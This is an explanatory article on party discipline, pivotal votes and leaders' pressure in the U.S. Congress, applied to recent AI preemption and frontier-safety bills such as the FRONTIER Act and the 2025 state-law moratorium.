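# Party discipline, retirement and the leverage of individual legislators over AI bills in the United States

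## What AI bills Congress is fighting over and how a bill passes

Since at least 2024, members of Congress and state legislators in the United States have argued over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI), and in several of those fights one member seemed to decide the outcome alone. Political scientists have studied such moments for decades. They measure party discipline, which is how much pressure and reward make members vote with their party beyond what agreement would produce. They also study what members do once they decide to retire, and how far a legislature's rules let one member hold up a bill that most colleagues want. AI bills are a useful case because they split each party internally, so leaders cannot reliably predict a member's vote from party affiliation.

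Votes and public statements don't always show which members changed a bill's outcome. A senator who denounces a bill and votes no does not change the outcome if the bill passes 70 to 30. A committee chair who never schedules the same bill may have killed it without any recorded vote. The influence of a member who supplies the last vote a bill needs is harder to judge, because party leaders may have had two more members willing to vote yes if asked.

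### Preemption and frontier safety requirements

Members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Much of the fighting is over two kinds of provision, which often appear in the same bill.

Preemption is a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. The Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can displace a state statute without the state's agreement. Frontier safety requirements are legal duties on developers of the most capable AI models, such as published safety plans, incident reports, audits or a shutdown capability. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day.)

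The FRONTIER Act has a clause of each kind. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how the company checks whether its models could cause a catastrophe and how it responds to what it finds. The developer would have until a year after enactment or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over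 the previous 36 months, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Catastrophes are single incidents in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. They include incidents in which a model helps someone build a biological weapon, if the help was not publicly available elsewhere, or evades its developer's control.

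Section 9, the preemption clause, would bar states and cities from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas the bill itself regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on how people deploy and use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what they buy. Trahan's office identifies the targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which are all state versions of the same safety duties.

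The 2025 moratorium was a much broader form of preemption. It would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed number of years and offered almost no federal rules in exchange. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, falls somewhere between, and the FRONTIER Act descends from it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft paired a three-year preemption clause with transparency duties, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification. The law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the clause would not apply to models after deployment or to laws of general applicability. State rules on companion chatbots would therefore survive, but state laws on frontier developers might not.

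Members of the same party disagree about such bills because the bills trade preemption of state law for new federal duties, and members value the two parts differently. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. Other Republicans defend the states' right to legislate, particularly on matters involving children. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the moratorium and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri fought it. Still others accept preemption but dislike the new federal duties. Because Republicans can oppose the same bill for opposite reasons, a concession that wins over one may lose another.

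Democrats disagree about something different. Most of them favor safety duties but differ over what to concede for them. A Democrat who expects a Republican president to accept binding rules only in return for preemption has a reason to make the deal. A Democrat from a state with its own safety statute would be giving up a law already enacted for one that the Commerce Department would administer, under a president who has promised little regulation. Trahan put her name to the June draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. One safety group separately complained that the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption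 of state laws* (2026).

### From committee to the president's desk

A bill starts in committee. The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to its Energy and Commerce and science committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before Energy and Commerce. Most bills never leave committee. The chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing and a vote, and can stop it by doing nothing. A discharge petition signed by 218 House members can still force a bill to the floor.

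The majority party controls the House floor schedule and the terms of debate. Some House Democrats who wanted AI safeguards in September 2026 therefore had to appeal to the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until the House had passed them, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported. Once a bill reaches a vote, a simple majority of those voting passes it, and a tie defeats it.

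Many votes in Congress are voice votes, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and no one records how each member voted. In a roll call, the clerk records each member's position by name. Nearly everything political scientists know about party discipline comes from roll calls. This skews the evidence because leaders tend to bring up bills they expect to pass, so roll calls include few of the bills that a handful of reluctant members killed in private.

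The Senate is harder to get through because its rules let senators debate a bill indefinitely, and ending the debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. A bill with 55 supporters therefore usually fails without a vote on the bill itself. After the 2024 elections, GZERO Media's *Republicans regain control of the Senate* noted that Republicans lacked the 60 votes needed to advance most legislation and would have to work with Democrats. The Senate can skip the 60-vote step by unanimous consent, a shortcut for uncontroversial business, but a single senator can object.

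Supporters of a contested bill can improve its odds through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes, but the law caps debate on a reconciliation bill at 20 hours, so no such vote is needed. However, a senator can object to any provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes them only incidentally to some other purpose, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. An AI preemption clause is not obviously about money, so in 2025 its Senate drafters tied it to federal broadband funds.

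The other way is to attach the provision to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defense authorization. The 60-vote threshold still applies, but a senator who dislikes an AI clause in the defense bill has to vote against the whole package, including the military pay raise, or persuade the negotiators to drop the clause before the vote. The main dispute tends to happen in that negotiation, among a few committee leaders, and the final roll call shows little of it.

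Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president. If the president signs it, it becomes law. If the president vetoes it, it dies unless two-thirds of those voting in each chamber override the veto (290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate). If the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned by then. The president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other.

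A recent non-AI bill, which shortens federal environmental reviews for energy projects, moved quickly through the final steps of passage. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November 2026, and the House followed 249 to 176 on December 1 (News From The States, *US House clears bill to streamline federal environmental permitting*, 2026). President Donald Trump signed it two days later (News From The States, *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews*, 2026). Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so at least nine of the 62 votes came from outside the party. Many Democrats objected to the bill, but enough of them supported it that no single opponent in either party could have stopped it on the floor.

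### Party strengths before and after the November 2026 elections

The 119th Congress (2025–2026) opened with one of the narrowest House majorities on record. The Clerk's *Official List of Members of the House of Representatives* (2025) listed 219 Republicans and 215 Democrats, with one seat vacant. After one member from each party resigned in April 2026, the House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* showed 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, one independent and two vacancies. Before the session began, PolitiFact explained that in a House split 217–215, one Republican defection would defeat a bill by producing a 216–216 tie if Democrats stayed united. In the Senate, Republicans had 53 seats and Democrats had 47, counting Bernie Sanders and Angus King, independents who sit with the Democrats.

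Democrats took both chambers from Republicans in the elections of November 3, 2026. They won the Senate that night, as PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported, and will hold 56 seats, counting the two independents. In the House they had secured at least 258 seats by November 22, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). By December 5 the count had reached 260, with two Louisiana seats still to go to a runoff. The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Trump still president.

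| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 219 Republicans, 215 Democrats, 1 vacancy | 53 Republicans, 47 Democrats |
| After the April 2026 resignations | 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, 1 independent, 2 vacancies | 53 Republicans, 47 Democrats |
| From January 2027 | 260 Democrats, 173 Republicans, 2 seats undecided | 56 Democrats, 44 Republicans |

These figures change which votes are scarce. In 2025 and 2026, Republicans could pass a bill through the House only if almost all of them voted for it, and in the Senate they needed seven Democrats to reach 60 votes. From January, Democrats can lose dozens of their House members and still pass a bill. If they all vote together, they need only four Republican senators to end debate, but overriding a veto would take about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects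 in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto will shape AI legislation more than the new majorities will. In Londono's account, members of the new Congress want strict rules while the administration prefers a light touch, and Londono hopes the result will be a modest law. Londono opposes strict regulation, but the arithmetic behind the forecast is sound, because Democrats cannot enact a bill alone unless Trump agrees to it.

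### The AI fights, by date

- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill.
- May 22, 2025: the House passes a reconciliation bill containing a ten-year moratorium, 215 to 214.
- July 1, 2025: the Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from that bill.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, California's second attempt at a frontier safety law.
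- December 2025: Congress passes the annual defense authorization without the preemption clause that some Republican leaders had sought.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act, with three years of preemption.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act.
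- January 3, 2027: the 119th Congress ends, and every bill it has not passed lapses.

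## When a single vote decides the outcome

A member is pivotal if switching their vote, with all other votes fixed, would change the outcome. Whether a bill has any pivotal members depends on the size of the majority, who turns up, and how many votes the bill needs to pass.

### How many votes a majority can lose

Suppose every member votes, all M members of the majority party start out in favor of a bill, and all m members of the minority oppose it. If d majority members defect, the vote is M − d to m + d. A tie defeats the bill, so M − d must be larger than m + d, which means d must be smaller than (M − m)/2. The most defections the majority can survive is therefore

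⌈(M − m)/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. At 217–215, half the margin is 1 and the formula gives zero. At 220–213, half the margin is 3.5, which rounds up to 4, so the majority can lose three members and still win 217–216.

| House split | When | Defections the majority survives | Closest winning vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 217–215 | the split Republicans feared for early 2025 | 0 | 217–215 |
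| 220–215 | result of the 2024 elections | 2 | 218–217 |
| 220–213 | April 2025 | 3 | 217–216 |
| 219–212 | July 2025 | 3 | 216–215 |
| 219–213 | September 2025 | 2 | 217–215 |
| 218–213 | January 2026 | 2 | 216–215 |
| 260–173 | January 2027, two seats undecided | 43 | 217–216 |

Losing a seat sometimes doesn't change how many defections the majority can absorb, because that number is rounded down. When Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, resigned in July 2025, the House split went from 220–212 to 219–212. Speaker Mike Johnson could lose three Republican votes and still pass a bill before the resignation, and the number was still three afterward, according to Erie News Now's *Speaker Johnson's narrow House majority shrinks further*. It fell to two when a Democrat won a special election in Virginia that September.

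Each absent member of the majority also reduces its margin by one vote. A defector reduces it by two, because the yes side loses a vote and the no side gains one. At 220–213, seven absent Republicans would have produced a 213–213 tie without anyone in the party voting no.

On a handful of days in the first weeks of 2026, so many House Republicans were away that the party had no working majority on the floor, according to Axios' *The midterms are cracking Mike Johnson's grip on House votes* (2026). That January, leaders summoned Wesley Hunt, a Texas Republican campaigning for the Senate, back to Washington for a vote on limiting President Trump's power to wage war in Venezuela. The vote stayed open for nearly 30 minutes with the measure ahead 215–214, when one more vote against it would have caused a tie and defeated it.

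In the Senate, the formula needs a small correction because the vice president breaks ties. With 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, the formula allows two defections. A third makes the vote 50–50, and a Republican vice president can then pass the bill. A reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority, could therefore pass despite three Republican defections in 2025 and 2026. The Senate passed the 2025 budget package this way on July 1, 2025, when three Republicans voted no and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie.

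Ending debate on an ordinary bill took 60 votes, so Republicans needed at least seven Democrats, plus one more for each Republican who defected. The threshold is three-fifths of all senators in office, not just those present, so an absent supporter hurts as much as a no vote. A single Republican holdout had less leverage on an ordinary bill than on reconciliation because an eighth Democrat could take the holdout's place. On a reconciliation bill that all Democrats opposed, no one could replace another holdout once three Republicans had defected.

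With a 56–44 Senate majority from January 2027, Democrats can lose five of their members and still win a simple-majority vote. Vance would break a tie against them. Stevenson (2026) points out in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that John Fetterman, the Pennsylvania Democrat who has often crossed party lines, can no longer settle such a vote alone. Casey Burgat, who directs the legislative affairs program at George Washington University, told Stevenson that influence would move "from individual holdouts to groups of them."

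Michele Swers, who teaches American government at Georgetown, says in Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026) that small subsets of a party gain a lot of influence when majorities are narrow. House Democrats' cushion of about 43 votes removes most of that influence. Political Wire's *Democrats Find Peace in Size of Majority* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, gives projections of more than 20 members for the moderate Blue Dogs, more than 100 for the Progressive Caucus and at least 140 for the centrist New Democrats. The Blue Dogs are too few to sink a party-line bill by themselves, but either of the larger caucuses can if about 44 of its members hold together.

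### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Before a vote, leaders are usually unsure how some members will vote, so a member's leverage depends on how likely that member's vote is to decide the outcome. Suppose a bill needs three more yes votes and five members are undecided, each equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Any one of the five decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other four vote yes, because a yes then passes the bill and a no leaves it one vote short. The other four can vote in 2⁴ = 16 equally likely ways, and exactly two vote yes in six of them, so each undecided member has a 6/16, or 37.5 percent, chance of being decisive.

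That is high, but all five members have the same chance, and more than one can be pivotal in the same vote. The five split three to two, in either direction, in 20 of the 32 possible outcomes, and in each of those all three members on the winning side are pivotal. Reporters may single out one of them as the deciding vote, usually the last to announce, but the other two mattered just as much.

If n members are undecided, the bill needs k of their votes, and each independently votes yes with probability p, the probability that a given member's vote decides the outcome is C(n−1, k−1) · p^(k−1) · (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k−1 members out of n−1. With five undecided members and three votes needed, this probability is 37.5 percent if each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, but about 15 percent if each has an 80 percent chance of voting yes. With 25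 undecided members and 13 votes needed, it is about 16 percent even if each is equally likely to vote either way.

The weakest assumption is that legislators vote independently, since they talk to each other and watch the tally board. If the five undecided members agree to vote the same way, the group decides the outcome every time, but no individual member does, because a bill that wins all five has two votes to spare. A faction can therefore have leverage that none of its members has alone.

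### Krehbiel's pivots and the 2027 veto

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that the pivotal vote is usually the one that ends a filibuster (the use of unlimited debate to block a bill) or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

The model places each legislator on a single left-right line at an ideal point, the policy that legislator likes best. Existing law is also a point on the line, and members vote for a bill if it is closer to their ideal point than existing law is. In this example, senator 1 is the most liberal, senator 100 is the most conservative, and a conservative president is at the right-hand end.

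A bill that moves policy to the left will be vetoed, so it needs 67 votes, most likely from the 67 most liberal senators. Senator 67 is the veto pivot, and the bill becomes law only if that senator prefers it to existing law. The president will sign a bill that moves policy to the right, but it still needs 60 votes to end debate, most likely from senators 41 to 100. Senator 41 is the filibuster pivot. If existing law lies between the ideal points of senators 41 and 67, one of the two will object to any change, and nothing passes. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval.

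MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the model use the example of family leave, a case decided by who was president. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, Congress failed to override either veto, and Bill Clinton signed a similar bill within weeks of taking office in 1993.

Applied to AI, the model picks out different senators before and after January 2027:

| Type of AI bill | Votes needed | 2025–2026 Senate | From January 2027 |
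|---|---|---|---|
| Strict safety duties that Trump vetoes | 67 | all 47 Democrats and 20 Republicans | all 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans |
| Safety duties that Trump signs | 60 | all 47 Democrats and 13 Republicans | all 56 Democrats and 4 Republicans |
| Preemption with few federal duties, which Trump signs | 60 | all 53 Republicans and 7 Democrats | all 44 Republicans and 16 Democrats |

Overriding a veto also takes about 30 House Republicans, so the deciding votes on a strict safety bill belong to the eleventh most sympathetic Republican senator and roughly the thirtieth most sympathetic Republican representative. Each Democrat who defects has to be replaced by another Republican.

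Winning eleven Republican senators may not be much harder than winning four. Sarah Binder, a Brookings Institution scholar of the filibuster, told Stevenson that few senators sit near the middle, so a bill written to win four Republicans might have to move far enough from the Democrats' starting point to attract a dozen or more. If she is right, an AI bill with enough votes to end a filibuster in 2027 may also have enough to override a veto.

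A recent House vote on overriding a veto isn't encouraging for Democrats. On January 8, 2026, the House tried to override Trump's veto of a bill about land reserved for the Miccosukee tribe in Florida. The vote was 236 to 188, short of the 283 needed for a two-thirds majority (Clerk of the House, *Roll Call 8*, 2026). All 212 Democrats who voted supported the override, as did 24 of 212 Republicans, about 11 percent. An override in 2027 would need about 17 percent of House Republicans and 25 percent of Republican senators. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Stevenson that such coalitions no longer look inconceivable, mainly on proposals that take power back from the president. AI safety duties administered by the Commerce Department would not obviously fit that description.

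Londono's forecast of a modest AI law requires that existing federal law, which puts almost no duties on frontier developers, lie to the right of the gridlock interval, so that even the veto pivot, the eleventh Republican senator, wants somewhat more regulation. If that senator is content with existing law, the model predicts no new law unless Trump wants one.

The model assumes that legislators line up on a single left-right scale, but views on AI preemption don't fit that scale neatly. Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley are both conservative Republicans, yet they took opposite sides on the 2025 moratorium. A senator's estimated position on the scale, which comes from hundreds of roll calls on subjects like taxes and judges, may be a poor guide to that senator's vote on state AI laws. Statistical tests of the model have given mixed results even on ordinary legislation, and the filibuster pivot explains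 little about lawmaking before the 1970s. The model also leaves out party pressure. The number of votes a bill needs is well established, but the guess about which legislators will supply them is much less reliable.

### The House vote of May 22, 2025

The House passed the budget package containing the ten-year moratorium by 215 to 214, the closest vote in any of the AI fights. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) records that 215 Republicans voted yes, two voted no and one voted "present," while all 212 Democrats voted no.

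The two Republicans who voted no, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio, both cited the deficit. Andy Harris of Maryland, chairman of the hard-right House Freedom Caucus, voted present. Andrew Garbarino of New York and David Schweikert of Arizona did not vote. Both said they had missed the early-morning vote by accident, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025). None of the five cited the moratorium.

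The formula gives the actual margin of one vote. Republicans held 220 seats to the Democrats' 212, a margin of eight. The two Republican no votes reduced it by four, and Harris and the two absentees reduced it by three more. Republicans would have had no margin without three vacancies, all in seats held by Democrats who had died since March.

Read literally, the definition of a pivotal member covers nearly every Republican that morning. If any one of the 215 yes voters had voted no, the bill would have failed 214–215. If Harris, Garbarino or Schweikert had voted no, it would have failed on a 215–215 tie. So 218 Republicans could each have defeated it, and Massie and Davidson, who voted no, were the only ones who could not have changed the outcome. Harris, at least, seems to have understood this. He said he voted present to move the bill along, and compared with a yes, a present vote reduced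 the margin by one, while a no would have reduced it by two.

Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was one of the 215 members who voted for the bill. On June 3, twelve days after the vote, she wrote that she had not known it stripped states of the power to regulate AI for ten years, and that she "would have voted NO" if she had. She had not read the clause, on pages 278 and 279, and had trusted her Republican colleagues, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*. Mike Flood of Nebraska similarly told a town hall that he would have opposed the bill had he known it limited judges' power to hold people in contempt, according to *After muscling their bill through House, some Republicans have regrets*, a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

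Greene's no would have defeated the bill if all other votes had stayed the same. But The Daily Signal quotes Johnson as saying afterward, "We really had 217 votes this morning," counting the two absentees. With their votes added, the bill would have passed despite her no.

| Scenario | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote as it happened | 215 | 214 | passes |
| Greene votes no | 214 | 215 | fails |
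| Greene votes no; Garbarino and Schweikert vote yes | 216 | 215 | passes |
| Greene and Flood vote no; Garbarino and Schweikert vote yes | 215 | 216 | fails |
| The same, and Harris votes yes | 216 | 216 | fails on the tie |

Leaders would also have responded if Greene had objected on May 20. Dropping two pages about AI from a tax and spending bill would probably have been easier for them than losing the bill or finding another vote. Because she did not know about the clause, opponents of the moratorium may have lost a chance to get it removed, as well as her vote.

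Greene still had some leverage, because the Senate was going to change the bill and the House would have to vote again. She promised to vote no if the moratorium was still in it, in a post that the Washington Examiner (2025) reproduced, and repeated the promise at a hearing that week. Her promise was never tested, because the Senate removed the moratorium after a handful of Republicans there rebelled. The House agreed to the Senate's version by 218 to 214 on July 3, according to the Clerk of the House, and with the moratorium gone, Greene voted yes. If the moratorium had survived and Greene had kept her word, with everyone else voting as they did, the package would have passed 217–215, and one more member switching from yes to no would have produced a tie.

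### Reserve votes and oversized majorities

These calculations hold the other votes fixed, but party leaders work hard to change those votes. *Congressional Vote Options* (2003), by David King and Richard Zeckhauser, describes how leaders collect "if you need me" pledges from members who would rather vote no. Leaders call in the pledges if the vote is close enough for them to matter. Otherwise the members are free to vote with their districts.

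In a story from the 1950s, Leo O'Brien, a New York Democrat, had promised Speaker Sam Rayburn his vote on an offshore oil bill and then wanted to be released. Rayburn told him to sit in the front row and watch the doorkeeper, who would signal if his vote was not needed. O'Brien found thirteen other members there waiting for the same signal. In 1995, supporters of the B-2 bomber won a vote by 213 to 210, and Norm Dicks, the Washington Democrat who led them, boasted that he had six or seven more votes in reserve.

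A member's pledge to vote with the leader if needed works like a financial option. The leader gives the member a small favor for the promise and a second one if the vote is used. Suppose a leader would give 10 units of favors for a vote, but only if it is needed, and the chance of needing it is one half. The average is then 5 units. Giving 3 units for the pledge and 4 more if the vote is used also averages 5 (3 + ½ × 4), but the total never exceeds 7, and the leader secures the member's commitment before the opposition starts to organize.

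Leaders who call in pledges when a bill is just short of passing, and release everyone when it is far short, should win narrowly and lose heavily. King and Zeckhauser tested this on the votes that the magazine Congressional Quarterly named as the most important of each year from 1975 to 1998, excluding those that required a supermajority. The president's side won 59.6 percent of the votes on which the president took a position. In the House, it won 26 of the 34 decided by six votes or fewer, or 76.5 percent. In the Senate, it won 15 one-vote contests and lost three. The median House win was by 50 votes and the median loss by 69.

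These figures do not prove that pledges are the cause. Leaders keep bills off the floor when they expect to lose, which would also make narrow defeats rare, as King and Zeckhauser acknowledge. Their account of the 1990 vote on a constitutional amendment to ban flag burning is more direct evidence that members watch the count. When opponents reached the 144 votes they needed to block the amendment, 124 members had not yet voted, and 91 of them then voted for it. Among Democrats, the share voting yes rose from 28 percent before that point to 73 percent after it.

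Leaders have another reason to collect more votes than they need. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models a contest in which one side wins over legislators with favors and an opponent then gets a last chance to win some of them back. Suppose the bill needs three yes votes from the same five undecided members, who are otherwise indifferent, and the opponent will give up to 12 units of favors in total to defeat it.

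| Members the leader wins over | Members the opponent must win back | Favors owed to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 |

In a five-member legislature, an opponent facing a bare majority has to win back only one member, so the leader must make each of the three too expensive to buy. If the leader buys all five, the opponent has to win back three, and the leader can pay each member much less. The bigger coalition is cheaper, and no single member of it can decide the outcome. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a mistake in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when a bare majority forms. They conceded the error in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and repaired the condition with an extra assumption. The basic result, that a supermajority can cost less, was not in dispute.

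King and Zeckhauser expect narrow wins where nobody organizes a strong countercampaign, and Groseclose and Snyder expect large ones where somebody does. Under either theory, a one-vote margin is poor evidence that any particular member was decisive. The leader may have run out of votes, or may have stopped calling in pledges once the bill was safe. Johnson's remark about 217 votes fits the second explanation, but a speaker has good reason to say that after a close vote, whether or not it is true.

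A legislator can also cast the deciding vote without having leverage. Marjorie Margolies-Mezvinsky, a first-term Pennsylvania Democrat, cast the deciding vote for President Clinton's budget in 1993. She had promised voters that she would oppose a tax increase, but had privately promised party leaders her vote if they needed it. They needed it, and she lost her seat the next year.

Leaders sometimes run out of reserve votes, and those failures are more informative than narrow wins. House leaders bring most major bills to the floor through a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate. The minority normally opposes it as a bloc. Republicans under Johnson had set the record for failed rules by January 2026, according to Huder's *The Struggles of Speaker Johnson* (2026). A speaker schedules a rule expecting to win, so a defeat suggests that nothing the speaker was willing to offer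 could win the missing votes.

Even then, members who block bills usually do so in groups. NOTUS's *The Tiny House Majority Giving Mike Johnson Big Headaches* describes how six Republicans joined Democrats that month to defeat a labor bill, and how leaders then pulled two more bills they expected to lose. With a 218–213 majority, three defectors were enough to defeat the labor bill, so any one of the six could have voted with the party without changing the outcome. King and Zeckhauser would expect such surplus defections once members can see that a vote is lost.

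## How party leaders and the president put pressure on members

Party leaders can keep a bill off the floor or try to change how members vote on it, using favors, threats and help from the president. Political scientists agree that leaders control much of the schedule. They have argued for more than thirty years over how many votes leaders change, because a member who votes with the party may already agree with it.

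### The tools

Agenda control, or control of the schedule, is the tool that takes leaders the least effort, because they can use it without changing anyone's mind. It extends to amendments, because the special rule for a major bill usually limits which ones members may offer. Even an amendment that most of the House would support gets no vote if the rule excludes it. St. George reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026) that in mid-September 2026 the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from the costs of data centers, while no vote on AI regulation was in prospect. Members uneasy about AI could therefore vote on one of its local costs but not on regulating the models.

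Leaders can also put a disputed clause into a large bill that members want for other reasons. A Republican who dislikes an AI clause but cares more about the tax cuts packaged with it would vote against the clause alone but for the package. If many Republicans feel the same way, a clause that would lose badly by itself can pass with their votes. Some members may also miss the clause, as Marjorie Taylor Greene did in May 2025. The tactic can fail if a few members dislike the clause enough to vote down the package, or if the rules let opponents strike the clause separately.

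Leaders reward individual members with committee posts, floor time and money from the political action committees they run, and they can take posts away. *Unbundling Polarization* (Canen, Kendall and Trebbi, 2020) cites Phil Gramm, a Texas Democrat who backed President Reagan's economic program despite pressure from his party. In 1983, Democratic leaders refused to let Gramm keep his seat on the Budget Committee. He resigned from the House, ran for the same seat as a Republican and won. Democrats had about 100 more seats than Republicans, so losing him did not threaten their majority, but a similar loss would endanger a speaker's two-vote majority.

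Before pressing anyone, party leaders need to know who is wavering. They rely on whips, members who count their party's votes and round them up. House Democrats had 35 whips in 1977 and 64 by the mid-1980s, while Republicans went from 16 to 25. Before a difficult vote, each whip asks assigned colleagues whether they will support the leadership and records answers such as "leaning yes" or "yes if needed." Members could lie to get favors, but whips are hard to fool because they know members' districts and deal with the same people year after year. Reluctant members avoid answering more often than they lie.

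The president can veto a bill, promise to sign it, or appeal directly to a member's voters, but has no say over committee posts. A veto threat discourages wavering members of the president's party from voting yes, because they would anger the president and the bill would probably still not become law. The president can also endorse a member's primary opponent.

### Party pressure or shared views

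Keith Krehbiel pointed out in the 1990s that parties look strongest when their members already agree, which is when leaders least need to press them. If all 218 Republicans vote against a tax increase, the vote is weak evidence of discipline, because most of them would have voted that way without any leaders.

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins see the majority party as a kind of cartel that controls the agenda. Its members share a reputation with voters, and they let leaders run the schedule to protect it. Leaders keep a bill off the floor if most of the party opposes it. They press members hardest on votes that define what the party stands for and on procedural votes, because losing a procedural vote means losing control of the schedule.

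In their theory of conditional party government, John Aldrich and David Rohde argue that members decide how much power their leaders have. When a party's members agree with one another and differ sharply from the other party, they give leaders more authority because they expect to like the results.

If an AI bill splits both parties, Krehbiel's theory implies that members will vote as they prefer and that the outcome will depend on the senators at the filibuster and veto pivots. Aldrich and Rohde would expect leaders to lack the authority to impose a party position on such a bill. Cox and McCubbins would expect leaders to still have influence without a party position, because they can keep the bill off the floor.

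### The Snyder–Groseclose test

Snyder and Groseclose (1997), in *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, devised the best-known way to separate pressure from agreement. They assumed that leaders do not bother to twist arms when a bill is going to pass 350 to 80. Such votes should show what members want, while close votes should show what they want plus any party pressure. The test has four steps:

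1. Sort a Congress's roll calls into lopsided votes, in which the winning side had more than 65 percent, and close votes.
2. Estimate each member's ideal point from the lopsided votes alone.
3. For each close vote, fit the equation *vote = a + b × (ideal point) + c × (party)*, where *vote* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *party* is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans.
4. If *c* is too far from zero for chance to be a plausible explanation, count the vote as one that party influenced.

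If *c* is 0.3, a Democrat is 30 percentage points more likely to vote yes than a Republican with the same ideal point. If members vote only on their own views, *c* should be about zero.

Snyder and Groseclose found party pressure in both chambers in virtually every Congress from 1871 to 1995. In the House since the Second World War, it appeared especially often on procedural votes, and also on budgets, taxes, Social Security and welfare. They found little on moral issues and gun control, where they did not expect the two parties' leaders to disagree much. AI regulation probably resembles these issues more than those where pressure was common.

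McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, objected that the method finds party pressure where none exists, because lopsided votes reveal little about moderates. If a bill passes 350 to 80, the 80 are mostly at one end of the scale, and everyone in the middle votes the same way. A moderate Democrat and a moderate Republican can then seem to have the same ideal point when they do not. When they vote differently on close votes, the method attributes the difference to party.

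The appendix *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach* checks how often that approach detects party pressure where there is none. It simulates a House of 218 Democrats and 217 Republicans who vote on their own views plus some random error, with 1,000 votes repeated ten times for each setup. The test should have wrongly detected pressure about 1 percent of the time. It did so on 73.1 percent of close votes when the two parties' views overlapped little and members voted predictably, but the rate fell to about 1 percent with much more overlap. The first case is more relevant to Congress, where the parties have overlapped very little in recent decades.

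McCarty and colleagues then applied the test to 3,285 real House votes from five Congresses between 1957 and 1998. They found a party effect on 45.0 percent of close votes when they estimated ideal points from lopsided votes, and on 8.8 percent when they used all votes. For the 1997–98 Congress, the figures were 76.7 percent and zero. The lower figures have the opposite bias, however. If leaders press members on close votes, ideal points estimated partly from those votes already include some of the pressure, so the test understates it.

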